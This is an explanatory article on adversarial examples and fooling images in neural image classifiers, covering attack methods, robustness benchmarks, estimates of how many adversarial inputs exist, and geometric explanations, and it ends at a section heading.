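# How large the set of adversarial examples is, and what it means for benchmark accuracy as evidence of human-like perception

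## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and the argument about benchmarks

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of a category, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". Nearly all of the best classifiers are neural networks, functions with millions of adjustable numbers (weights) that developers tune on labelled pictures. The best networks label more than 90% of the pictures in standard tests correctly. They also give confident, wrong labels to pictures that a person cannot tell apart from correctly labelled ones, and to patterns in which a person recognizes nothing. Whether a high test score is a sign of human-like vision depends partly on how many such inputs exist and whether the tests contain any of them.

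### Images as points and classifiers as functions

A digital colour picture is a list of numbers. Each pixel has three, for red, green and blue, and each is a whole number from 0 to 255. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs and trucks, uses pictures 32 pixels wide and 32 high, so each picture is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Standard inputs for ImageNet, a much larger collection, have 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. If the numbers are used as coordinates, each picture is a point in a space with one dimension per number. This space, called the input space, contains every possible image of a given size. Researchers usually divide each value by 255, so that every coordinate runs from 0 to 1. Each coordinate has 256 possible values, so the CIFAR-10 input space contains 256^3,072 pictures (a number with about 7,400 digits), nearly all of which look like television static.

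A classifier maps each point in this space to a list of probabilities, one for each class. The probability of class c given picture x is written p(c | x). The class with the highest probability is the label, and that probability is the model's confidence. Confidence is only the result of a final arithmetic step, the softmax, which turns the network's raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. An ordinary classifier has no output for "none of these", so even for a picture of static, the probabilities for cat, truck and the other classes must add up to 100%.

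A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled pictures, the test set, which developers keep out of training and use only for scoring. The ImageNet contest gave every team about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories and scored all the teams on the same test set, which *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) puts at 100,000 pictures. The contest counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was missing from a model's five best guesses. By that measure the winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the organisers then retired the classification contest. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) claimed the first published score better than the 5.1% error of a trained human annotator, but added that this did not make machine vision better than human vision at recognising objects in general. When only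 the first guess counts, the best ordinary models reach 99.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, according to figures Bunzel collected in *VanillaBench* (2026).

### Small changes that flip the label

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took a picture x that a network labelled correctly and picked a wrong label. They then searched for the smallest perturbation r, a list of amounts to add to the pixel values, that would make the network give x + r that label. The exact minimum is too hard to compute for a neural network, so they approximated it with a standard optimiser that traded off the size of r against the loss for the wrong label. The loss is the penalty that training reduces, and it is low when the network gives the chosen label a high probability.

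The search succeeded on every picture Szegedy and colleagues tried, for every network. They altered randomly chosen photographs so that AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, labelled them as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 such examples was 0.0065 per pixel value, less than two steps on the scale of 0 to 255, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals. They named these inputs adversarial examples, meaning images changed slightly so that a model's label changes while a person's does not.

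Random noise causes far fewer errors than tailored changes do. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, tailored changes with an average size of 0.058 reduced one small network's accuracy on its training pictures from 100% to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on the same pictures. Adversarial examples built against one network can also fool another. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training digits into two non-overlapping halves and trained a network on each. Adversarial examples built against the first network raised the second network's error to only 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When the changes were scaled up to size 0.1, the error rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size. The two networks therefore shared a weakness, though at the smallest sizes most of the examples did not fool the second network.

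### One gradient step

A search of this kind is cheap because of the gradient. During training, software computes how much the loss would change if each weight moved a little. The same calculation works with the weights fixed and the pixels free, and then it yields, for every pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built a one-step recipe on this, the fast gradient sign method:

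δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ the weights, x the picture, y its correct label and ε the size of the change. The method uses only the sign of each rate, so every pixel value moves up by ε if raising it increases the loss, and down by ε if lowering it does.

In an invented example, a classifier labels a picture of CIFAR-10 size, which has 3,072 pixel values, as either cat or dog. The probability of cat is 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s is the cat score minus the dog score. The picture starts at s = 2, which is 88% confidence in "cat". Moving one pixel value across its whole range from 0 to 1 would change s by 0.05 on average. If every value moves by 8/255, about 0.031, in whichever direction lowers s, each move lowers s by only about 0.0016, but together the 3,072 moves lower it by about 4.8, to −2.8. The classifier is then 94% confident in "dog". If the direction of each move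 were random, most of the changes would cancel, and s would typically shift by less than 0.1.

Real networks are not linear, so a sum like this is an approximation. It was accurate enough for Goodfellow and colleagues to make a CIFAR-10 network of the time mislabel 87% of the altered pictures, with an average probability of 96.6% on the wrong labels. Stronger attacks take several small steps, recompute the gradient after each one, and reduce the total change whenever it exceeds the permitted size. This method, called projected gradient descent, is the one usually used.

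### How big a change counts as small

The size of a perturbation δ is commonly measured by its L∞ norm or its L2 norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, max |δᵢ|. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(Σ δᵢ²). The standard limit for CIFAR-10 is an L∞ norm of 8/255, which allows every value to change by up to 8 of the 255 steps, or about 3% of the range. For ImageNet it is usually 4/255. A common L2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. The L∞ and L2 limits allow different perturbations. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.7, well over the L2 limit. Changing one value by half its range stays within the L2 limit but far exceeds the L∞ limit.

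Neither norm measures how noticeable a change is to a person. Sliding a detailed photograph one pixel to the left can produce a very large norm with almost no visible difference. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) concedes the same about all the distances in common use and leaves the search for a better one to later work. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects instead that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detection programs catch nearly all such images, and that results on tiny CIFAR-10 pictures carry over poorly to larger ones. This matters a great deal for defending a deployed system but less for a comparison with human vision, since a program can flag a picture as tampered with without recognising what it shows.

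With a limit in place, a model has two scores. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that it labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation up to the limit. Nobody can try every perturbation, so testers run strong attacks and count the images that the model still labels correctly, which can only overstate robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (2020) set up a public leaderboard that scores models with a fixed set of attacks called AutoAttack. One CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard, for example, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a different attack cut that to 73.10%.

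Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report a standard CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%. The attacks made the network mislabel every test image it had classified correctly, using changes of at most 8/255.

The main remedy is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on images perturbed to fool it, with their original labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one problem nested inside another:

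min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part finds the permitted perturbation that most increases the loss L for the current weights, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower that worst-case loss, averaged (E) over the data. In practice, for each batch of pictures, the software takes a few gradient steps on the pixels and then one on the weights. Their wide network had a clean accuracy of 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network was 45.8% accurate under their strongest direct attack at a limit of 8/255.

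Robust accuracy has improved since then. The top model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in April 2026 had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%, and was trained with the help of 300 million synthetic images. On ImageNet, the most robust model in Bunzel's collection reached 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy at 4/255. Its clean accuracy is 12 points below that of the best ordinary model, although part of the gap comes from comparing different designs. When designs are matched, robust models on ImageNet lose an average of 8.5 points of clean accuracy.

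### Fooling images

Adversarial examples are very close to real pictures. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched instead for inputs that weren't based on real pictures. They ran an evolutionary algorithm against a version of AlexNet and kept the image that had scored highest so far for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. At each step, the algorithm copied one of these images at random, mutated the copy, and ran it through the network. The mutated copy then replaced the stored image for any class where the network gave it a higher probability.

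Results depended heavily on how the program built its images. One version started from random noise and mutated each pixel independently. After 20,000 generations, the classifier's median confidence was only 21.59%, though for 45 classes the program had produced an image that the classifier assigned to that class with at least 99% confidence. The other version used a small evolving network to compute each pixel's colour from its position, which favours stripes, symmetry and repeated motifs. After 5,000 generations, median confidence was 88.11%, and many images passed 99.99%. Gradient ascent on the pixels also produced mostly unrecognisable images that the classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence. Images that people find meaningless but a model confidently assigns to a class are called fooling images.

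Adding fooling images to the training data under their own label did not help on MNIST. After 15 rounds, evolution still produced new fooling images that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, a single round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network had apparently learned to detect images from the generator that made the fooling images, because it also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the same kind of generator into the "fooling" class.

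The word "meaningless" needs qualifying. Nguyen and colleagues relied on their own judgement that people would not recognise the images, and they point out that many contain real features of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. Some are recognisable once the viewer knows the label.

Adversarial examples and fooling images are separate failures. A person still recognizes an adversarial picture of a cat as a cat, but the network chooses the wrong class. A fooling image looks like nothing in particular to a person, and the network's mistake is being nearly certain of any class. Fixing one failure does not necessarily fix the other. Robust accuracy measures only how a network classifies images close to real pictures, so a network could keep the same label under every change of up to 8/255 to every test picture and still classify static as a lion with 99% confidence.

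### The argument

Put together, these findings suggest an argument about what benchmark scores can show.

1. A classifier confidently assigns to each class a vast set of inputs that people would not put there.
2. A benchmark samples almost none of these inputs.
3. A system that perceives as people do would largely agree with people on them.

Conclusion: high benchmark accuracy does not show that a model perceives as people do.

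The first premise is about how many adversarial examples there are, so a few images misclassified as ostriches or baseballs cannot establish it. Salvatore and colleagues define the region for a class c as all inputs x with p(c | x) above 0.9, and estimate that in a standard CIFAR-10 network it extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. Measurements are also needed to get from a figure like that to a size, and to find out what people would say about the inputs in the region.

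The second premise seems to conflict with the finding that nearly every test picture has an adversarial example close to it. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that both could be true if adversarial inputs are so improbable that they almost never appear in a test set, yet so densely spread that one lies near virtually every test case, much as there are rational numbers close to every real number. They said they did not know how often such inputs occur. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded, more harshly, that good test performance can be a Potemkin village, a façade that holds up only on naturally occurring data.

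Most of the argument's philosophical content is in the third premise, which is that perceiving as people do includes responding as people do to inputs that no camera would ever record. Someone who claims only that a model sorts ordinary photographs as people do can accept premises 1 and 2 without giving up that claim.

The premises also support a stronger conclusion. If premises 1 and 3 are both true, the model does not perceive as people do, whatever its score. Premise 2 explains how it could still score highly. A score that fails to show human-like perception may still be useful, since a model that mislabelled most ordinary photographs could be ruled out.

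## Counting and measuring the adversarial inputs around one image

Salvatore and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 0% for a standard CIFAR-10 network. This shows only that every picture the network labelled correctly has at least one adversarial example within 8/255 of it. A picture with one such example counts the same as a picture with trillions, but the first premise of the argument about benchmarks is about how many there are. Published answers include a very small volume and 10^300 separate regions around a single picture. Both could be true, because a huge number of regions can together fill very little volume.

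### Four meanings of "large"

The simplest measure is the number of pictures in the set. There are about 10^7,398 possible CIFAR-10 pictures. A change of at most 8/255 gives each of a picture's 3,072 pixel values 17 options, which are the original value, eight higher and eight lower. That makes 17^3,072, or about 10^3,780, pictures within 8/255 of any given picture. The true number is somewhat lower for pictures with values near 0 or 255, which have fewer options. An all-black picture, which can only get brighter, has 9^3,072, or about 10^2,931. Suppose only one in 10^100 of the 10^3,780 neighbours were adversarial. There would still be about 10^3,680 adversarial pictures, but someone testing neighbours at random would almost certainly never find one, because 10^100 is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

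Share of volume is the fraction of some surrounding region that the set fills. It can be tiny even when the set contains a huge number of inputs. For example, the 10^3,780 neighbours of a picture make up only about one part in 10^3,618 of the input space.

Probability is how often a particular random process produces a member of the set. If the process picks points uniformly from a region, the probability equals the set's share of the region's volume. For other processes, the two can be very different. For example, a working camera produces almost nothing but photographs, even though photographs fill a negligible share of the input space and static fills nearly all of it.

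A set's dimension is the number of independent directions in which it extends. A cube with sides of 0.99 inside the input space extends in all 3,072 dimensions, but its volume is 0.99^3,072, or about 4 × 10^−14, because the 1% reduction in side length compounds across every dimension. Greyscale pictures have equal red, green and blue values at every pixel, so they extend in only 1,024 dimensions. Their volume is therefore exactly zero, even though there are about 10^2,466 of them.

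By the textbook definition, the set of adversarial examples around an image always has the full 3,072 dimensions. A network's scores change continuously as pixel values change, so if a wrong class leads by some margin at one adversarial point, it also leads at every point close enough to that one. Each adversarial example therefore sits in a small, full-dimensional ball of others. To get a useful measure of dimension, researchers have to count only the directions in which the set extends a certain distance.

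### Counting perpendicular directions

An ordinary gradient attack steps in the one direction that raises the loss fastest. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) looked for the largest set of mutually orthogonal perturbations r₁, r₂, …, rₖ, each with an L2 norm of at most ε and each raising the loss by at least γ.

They treated the loss as linear near the picture, so that a step r raises it by r · ∇J, where ∇J is the gradient of the loss. A full step of length ε straight along the gradient then raises it by ε‖∇J‖. Let α = γ / (ε‖∇J‖), which is the rise needed as a fraction of the rise from that best possible step. In a space of d dimensions, the largest possible number of perpendicular perturbations is

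k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, d)

where the brackets mean rounding down. The reason is Pythagoras's theorem. The squares of the gradient's components along k perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than the square of its length. If each component is at least α times the length, then kα² is at most 1. An attacker reaches the maximum by tilting all k directions equally towards the gradient. If a fifth of the full step along the gradient is enough to change the label, α is 0.2 and there are 25 perpendicular directions that work. If the attack needs half the full step, there are only four.

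Tramèr and colleagues tried several values of γ for each picture and kept the one that gave the most misclassified perturbations. With ε = 5, they found an average of 44.28 perpendicular adversarial directions per picture for a simple network trained on MNIST, whose pictures have 784 dimensions. The most vulnerable pictures had over 200. On average, 24.87 of the directions also fooled a second, deeper network. Perturbations picked at random from the space that the directions span, again with a norm of 5, fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. For two convolutional networks, the type more common in image recognition, they found only 15.18 directions on average, of which 2.24 transferred.

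An L2 norm of 5 is a large change for an MNIST picture. Spread evenly, it changes every pixel by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times the average size of the changes that took the small network of Szegedy and colleagues to zero accuracy. Because k is proportional to the square of ε in the formula, halving the permitted size would leave about a quarter as many directions. The figure of 44 therefore applies only at this rather generous limit. It also includes only directions partly aligned with the gradient, and there could be others if the boundary is curved.

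### Attacking through a random subset of dimensions

In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) instead let projected gradient descent change only a random selection of each picture's pixel values. If adversarial examples existed only in a few special directions, a random selection would usually miss them. They tested the attack on 10,000 pictures against a ResNet-50, a widely used network design, trained on ImageNet. Attacks became markedly less successful only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the values, or about 15,000 of the 150,528 in an ImageNet input.

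Having fewer values to change is equivalent to having a smaller permitted perturbation. Godfrey and colleagues found that if the attacker controls k of d dimensions, success depends almost entirely on the quantity

ε · (k/d)^(1/q)

For an Lp limit with p above 1, q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1, so it is 1 for L∞ and 2 for L2. When success was plotted against this quantity, the curves for different values of k nearly coincided on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

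A linear classifier whose weights all have roughly the same size w behaves this way. Under an L∞ limit, the attacker can move each of the k values by ε, which changes the score by kεw. Under an L2 limit, the attacker can move all k values by only ε/√k each, which changes the score by √k · εw. To change the score by the same amount as an attacker who controls every value, an attacker who controls 1% of them therefore needs an L∞ limit 100 times as large, but an L2 limit only 10 times as large.

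In the invented cat-and-dog classifier from the previous section, each value could lower the cat score's lead of 2 by about 0.0016, so an attacker would need to control about 1,275 of the 3,072 values to erase the lead. An attacker who controlled only 10% of the values would have to change each one by about 33/255.

So adversarial examples also exist in random slices of the input space, but a slice with fewer dimensions requires a larger change to the image. The 10% figure would fall with a larger ε, so it is not the dimension of the set of adversarial examples. Godfrey and colleagues also counted an attack as successful when the network had already misclassified the unchanged image, so their success rates include the network's ordinary errors.

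### One perturbation for a hundred pictures

Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, estimated the number of adversarial inputs around one image. Fort searched for a single perturbation P that changes the labels of many pictures at once, each to a label chosen in advance. For example, the first picture plus P is classified as a tree, and the second plus P as a plane. The search uses plain gradient descent on the average loss for the chosen labels, changing only P.

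Fort attacked a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, using CIFAR-10 photographs enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels and target classes picked at random. In batches of up to about 160 pictures, 200 steps of optimisation gave every picture its assigned label. Larger batches produced more successes in total but also some failures, and Fort suspects that the optimiser concentrated on the easier pictures. Giving random noise an assigned label was about as easy as giving one to a photograph.

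To turn this into a number of regions, Fort used a simple model. Imagine N cells around each picture, each of them a region where the network is confident of some class. Take a perturbation that carries every picture into some cell. If there are C classes, the chance that one picture lands in its assigned class is 1/C. If the cells around different pictures are independent, the chance that all n pictures do so is (1/C)^n. With N cells to try, at least one success is likely when N × (1/C)^n is at least 1. The largest n that an attacker can manage therefore gives

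N ≈ C^n

For C = 1,000 and n = 100, N is 1,000^100, or 10^300. For n = 160, it would be 10^480. Fort says only that the exponent is of the order of 100, which is sensible because each extra picture multiplies the estimate by 1,000.

There is good reason to doubt this number, because the perturbations were bigger than the usual limit. Higher resolution allowed smaller changes, but even at 224 × 224 Fort calls their L∞ norms large compared with 8/255. Some of the cells therefore fall outside the neighbourhood that the robust accuracy figures cover.

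A more serious problem is that the argument infers the number of regions around one picture from the number of possible label combinations across many pictures. Suppose a classifier has two classes, and near each of 100 pictures the boundary between them is flat, with a different tilt for each picture. If the 100 tilts are linearly independent, an attacker can always find one perturbation that moves each picture to whichever side of its boundary the attacker chooses. All 2^100 combinations of labels are then possible, so the formula gives about 10^30 regions around each picture, although there are only two. An input space with 150,528 dimensions can easily contain 100 independent tilts, so multi-attacks can succeed without an astronomical number of regions. Their success does show that one perturbation can steer over a hundred pictures separately. The figure of 10^300 also depends on assuming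 that each cell's class is like an independent random draw.

Fort's experiments on single pictures are more direct evidence. In one, adding multiples of a perturbation (P, 2P, 3P and so on) to a photograph of a container ship made the network assign it to ten classes chosen in advance, so one straight line passed through at least ten different regions. In another, Fort found two perturbations that define a plane through the input space, and chose the class of each of 288 points on it. On a map of the plane, the points that the network labels "laptop" spell AGI, and those it labels "turtle" outline a tortoise, on a background of "daisy". These experiments show that many regions surround a single picture, but a few hundred points are too few to confirm a count of regions with 300 digits.

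The number of regions also depends on the network's training. Fort found that networks trained on randomly shuffled labels were easier to multi-attack than networks trained on real labels. Averaging the outputs of several networks made multi-attacks harder.

### Estimating a very small share

The share of neighbours that are adversarial is easier to define than the number of regions. You can estimate it by adding random perturbations to a picture and counting how often the label changes, but if the share is one in 10^20, no feasible number of tries will find a failure. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) gets round this with a modified form of adaptive multi-level splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a chain of fairly common ones.

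To measure how close a perturbed picture is to being misclassified, Webb and colleagues subtracted the score of the original class from the highest score of any other class. The difference is negative while the original label holds and reaches zero when the label changes.

1. Draw 10,000 points at random from the permitted region and compute the gap for each.
2. Keep the 10% that are closest to failing, and record the lowest gap among them as a threshold.
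3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again, and move each copy about at random, rejecting any move that falls below the threshold.
4. Repeat with the new points until the threshold reaches zero.

Each full round multiplies the estimated share by 0.1. Estimating a probability of 10^−20 therefore takes about 20 rounds, whereas plain sampling would need more than 10^20 tries.

Webb and colleagues first checked the method on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide, because software could prove for each of 500 safety properties whether any input violated it. It showed that 172 of the properties could be violated. Plain sampling with 10 billion points missed eight of these. The new method found violations of all 172, and typically took about three seconds where plain sampling took three minutes. They then applied it to image classifiers trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10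 and CIFAR-100, the largest with about two million weights. As they shrank the permitted perturbation, the estimated share of adversarial inputs fell smoothly to levels that plain sampling could not detect. The two methods agreed closely wherever plain sampling worked.

The method needs a cutoff because it would run forever on a picture with no adversarial neighbours. In their tests of networks trained to be robust, Webb and colleagues set the cutoff at e^−250, about 3 × 10^−109, and treated any smaller share of adversarial neighbours as zero. A CIFAR-10 picture with a share just below the cutoff could still have about 10^3,671 adversarial neighbours within 8/255. Webb and colleagues accept this limitation. They recommend their measure where inputs vary by chance, and say that the distance to the nearest failure may matter more against a deliberate attacker.

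Checking such estimates is still difficult. *SCARCE* (2026) tests a newer rare-event method on MNIST against a million random perturbations per picture. A million samples can reliably measure the share of adversarial inputs only if it is well above one in a million. For much smaller shares, researchers have to trust the method or compare it with another rare-event method.

### How often random noise succeeds

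Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, measured how often random noise changes a label that was correct to begin with. They trained 229 networks by 13 different methods. One was an ordinary ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, with a clean accuracy of 94.85% on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero. But when they added uniform random noise of up to 0.03 per pixel value, which is just under 8/255, an average of 97.64% of the noisy versions kept the correct label.

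The other 2.36% is a much larger share than figures like 10^−20, but it is an average over very different pictures and a poor guide to a typical one. The label stayed the same under at least 99% of the noise for 89.82% of the pictures, and under at least 90% of the noise for 95.04%. So at least three fifths of all the failures came from the most fragile tenth of the pictures.

The figures also depend on the kind of noise. At a nominal size of 0.12, the same network correctly classified 47.07% of pictures with uniform noise and 30.6% with Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve and occasionally makes larger changes. The set of misclassified inputs was the same in both tests, so the difference came from how the noise was sampled.

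A network that fails less often under random noise is not necessarily harder to attack. Zhang and colleagues trained another ResNet-18 on pictures with random noise added, and the failure rate under noise of up to 0.03 fell from 2.36% to 0.88%, but accuracy under AutoAttack was still zero. They also adversarially trained a network with projected gradient descent. It failed on only 0.37% of the noisy versions and resisted attacks better, with 46.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, but its accuracy on clean pictures dropped to 83.83%.

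### Counting with proofs

Sampling gives only an estimate. A verifier is a program that can prove that no input in a given region violates a requirement, or find one that does. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) used verifiers to count all the violations in a region. They define the violation rate as the fraction of inputs in the region that violate the requirement.

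Their exact method uses the verifier to check whether any input in the region violates the requirement and whether any input satisfies it. If none violates it, the violation rate there is 0%, and if none satisfies it, the rate is 100%. If the region contains both kinds, the program cuts it in half and repeats both checks on each half. It continues until every piece contains only one kind, then adds up the sizes of the pieces that violate the requirement. In a small example with two input variables, 8,951 of the 10,201 points on a grid were violations.

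The number of pieces grows very fast as inputs are added. Marzari and colleagues prove that the counting problem is #P-complete, and computer scientists believe such problems are harder than finding a single solution. The exact method took three to four hours for networks with two inputs and had not finished after 24 hours with five inputs. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 inputs, and cutting each dimension in half once would make 2^3,072 pieces, or about 10^925.

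They therefore built an approximate version. It finds some violations by random sampling and cuts the region so that about half of them fall on each side. It then keeps one side at random and repeats until the remaining piece is small enough for an exact count. It scales that count back up and makes a small deduction for safety to estimate the violation rate for the whole region. The program makes 350 such estimates and takes the lowest, which is guaranteed to be a correct lower bound with at least 99% probability. It gets an upper bound in the same way by counting the inputs that satisfy the requirement.

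This worked for a network with ten inputs, where the result was between 74.25% and 77.23% after five hours. It also worked for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks have five inputs each. For one of these networks, between 2.35% and 5.22% of the inputs in the tested region led to the wrong advice, whereas an ordinary verifier would have reported only that at least one input did.

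Image classifiers are far larger than this, and the rarity of adversarial inputs is a second obstacle. The approximate method uses random sampling to find the violations that guide its cuts. If only one neighbour in 10^100 were adversarial, sampling would find none, and there would be nothing to guide the cuts. The lower bound would still be valid, but it could be too far below the true rate to be useful. For full-size pictures, we currently have only estimates of the number of adversarial neighbours, not proven counts.

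### Why noise misses what attacks find

*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) argues that the adversarial volume must be very small, because otherwise anyone could find an adversarial example by adding random noise to a picture a few times. The measurements agree with this claim about the share of volume around a typical picture, although noise changed the label more than 10% of the time for about one picture in twenty in the test by Zhang and colleagues. However, the claim places almost no limit on the number of adversarial examples.

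Suppose that every pixel value in an image given to the cat-and-dog classifier moves either up or down by exactly 8/255, which gives 2^3,072, or about 10^925, possible patterns. If all the values matter equally, at least 2,174 of the 3,072 must move in the harmful direction to change the label. An attacker who knows the gradient can move all 3,072 in the harmful direction. Random noise moves about 1,536 that way, give or take a few dozen, just as 3,072 coin flips come up about half heads. The chance that random noise moves at least 2,174 that way is about one in 10^120, but there are so many patterns that more than 10^800 of them still change the label.

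The same thing happens with L2 perturbations, where the permitted region is a ball. Suppose a flat boundary cuts off part of the ball, and every point beyond it gets a wrong label. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a formula for how far from the centre the boundary must be to cut off a share ρ of the volume. For a ball of radius ε in a large number of dimensions d, the distance is approximately

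v = (ε/√d) · Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With d = 3,072, a boundary that cuts off 1% of the ball is only 4.2% of the way from the centre to the edge. If the boundary is 10% of the way out, about one part in 70 million of the ball lies beyond it. If it is halfway out, the share is about 10^−194. An attack can cross the halfway boundary with half its permitted size, but random noise would almost never cross it. At the usual L2 limit for CIFAR-10, the ball contains roughly 10^3,000 8-bit pictures, and about 10^2,800 of them would lie beyond the halfway boundary.

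Random noise affects the label less than a tailored perturbation of the same norm because most of its length lies in directions that hardly matter to the label. In 3,072 dimensions, typically only about 1/√3,072 of its length, or one part in 55, lies along any given direction, including the one that leads to the boundary. The rule of Godfrey and colleagues gives the same factor if it holds all the way down to a single random dimension, where an attacker with an L2 limit would need a perturbation about 55 times as long. Tramèr and colleagues measured the distance to the boundary for three kinds of MNIST model. It was shortest in adversarial directions, longer toward the nearest test picture of another class, and longest in random directions.

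Real boundaries are curved, and pictures differ greatly in how close they are to one. Noise will change a picture's label fairly often if the boundary is only a few per cent of the permitted distance away, but practically never if it is half the permitted distance away. An attack will succeed in both cases. An ordinary network can therefore label more than 97% of noisy pictures correctly and still mislabel every picture under attack.

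## Why high-dimensional geometry puts errors close to every image

Random noise seldom pushes a picture across the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes, even when the boundary is close. Some explanations attribute this closeness to the number of dimensions itself, and others to what training does with those dimensions. Which explanation is right matters for the argument about benchmarks, because if high dimension alone made adversarial examples unavoidable, human vision would have them too, and they could not count as a difference between models and people.

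### Many tiny changes add up

The best-known explanation comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. A linear classifier, like the invented cat-and-dog one, multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose a picture has D pixel values, and each weight is either +m or −m. If an attacker changes every value by ε and matches the sign of each change to its weight, the total shift is

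ε · m · D

If the signs are random instead, most of the changes cancel. Each change has a variance of (εm)², and the variances of independent changes add up, so the typical shift (one standard deviation) is

ε · m · √D

The chosen pattern is therefore √D times as effective as a random one, which is 28 times for MNIST, 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet. The factor is somewhat smaller if the weights differ in size (about 310 for ImageNet if they follow a bell curve). The L∞ norm of the perturbation is ε however many pixels the picture has.

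Deep networks are nonlinear, but developers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. The common rectified linear unit, for example, passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that a linear model has the same weakness. Their logistic regression model, which told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, got 99% wrong when the attack could change each pixel by 0.25.

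The same arithmetic explains why training on noisy pictures is a poor defence. Random noise changes a linear score by zero on average, so it rarely produces a difficult training example. One of their MNIST networks misclassified 89.4% of pictures made with the fast gradient sign method. Training with random noise of fixed size on every pixel only lowered the error to 86.2%, while adversarial training of a larger version lowered it to 17.9%.

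### More pixels, same weakness

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Tanay and Griffin objected that the linear argument ignores how the image's original score changes with the dimension D. If the weights and pixel values keep the same general distribution as D grows, that score also grows in proportion to D, so the attack still shifts it by the same fraction.

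They tested this by enlarging the pictures of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplied the number of dimensions by 51, and adding a little noise. A linear classifier had a 2.7% error rate at both sizes. To make it misclassify 99% of the digits, the perturbation needed an L2 norm of 4.6 on the small pictures and 31 on the large ones. If spread evenly, both perturbations would change each pixel by about 0.16, and they were equally visible at the two sizes.

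Tanay and Griffin also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every picture is random static, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. Training gives the left half weights near zero and the right half roughly equal weights. An attacker who follows the gradient therefore turns the black half grey and then white, and by then a person would change the label too.

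The factor of √D still holds despite this objection. In the black-and-white problem, a chosen pattern moves the score about 70 times as far as a random one, because 5,000 pixels have nonzero weights. That factor compares two perturbations of the same picture, so it explains why attacks succeed where noise fails, but not why the successful attack is too small to see.

Their own explanation is that the boundary tilts. A simple classifier might average the pictures in each of two classes and assign a new picture to the class with the closer average. Its boundary is flat and lies halfway between the two averages. If the pictures hardly vary in some direction, the boundary can tilt along that direction so that it passes much closer to all of them, while almost none change sides.

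Tanay and Griffin calculated how many labels change when the boundary tilts, assuming the data follow a bell curve. If the variance along the direction of tilt is a millionth of the variance across the boundary, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels. The distance from a typical picture to the boundary is proportional to the cosine of the angle, so it shrinks by a factor of 6.3. If the pictures do not vary in that direction, the tilt can approach 90° and the distance can approach zero without changing any labels, so test accuracy on natural pictures does not indicate how close the boundary is.

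In their experiments with linear classifiers, the tilt depended on regularisation, a penalty on large weights. A strong penalty kept the boundary near the halfway position, while a weak one let it tilt along low-variance directions to fit quirks of the training data. The mathematics covers only flat boundaries, but *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to deep networks and conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

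### Predicting attacks from errors in noise

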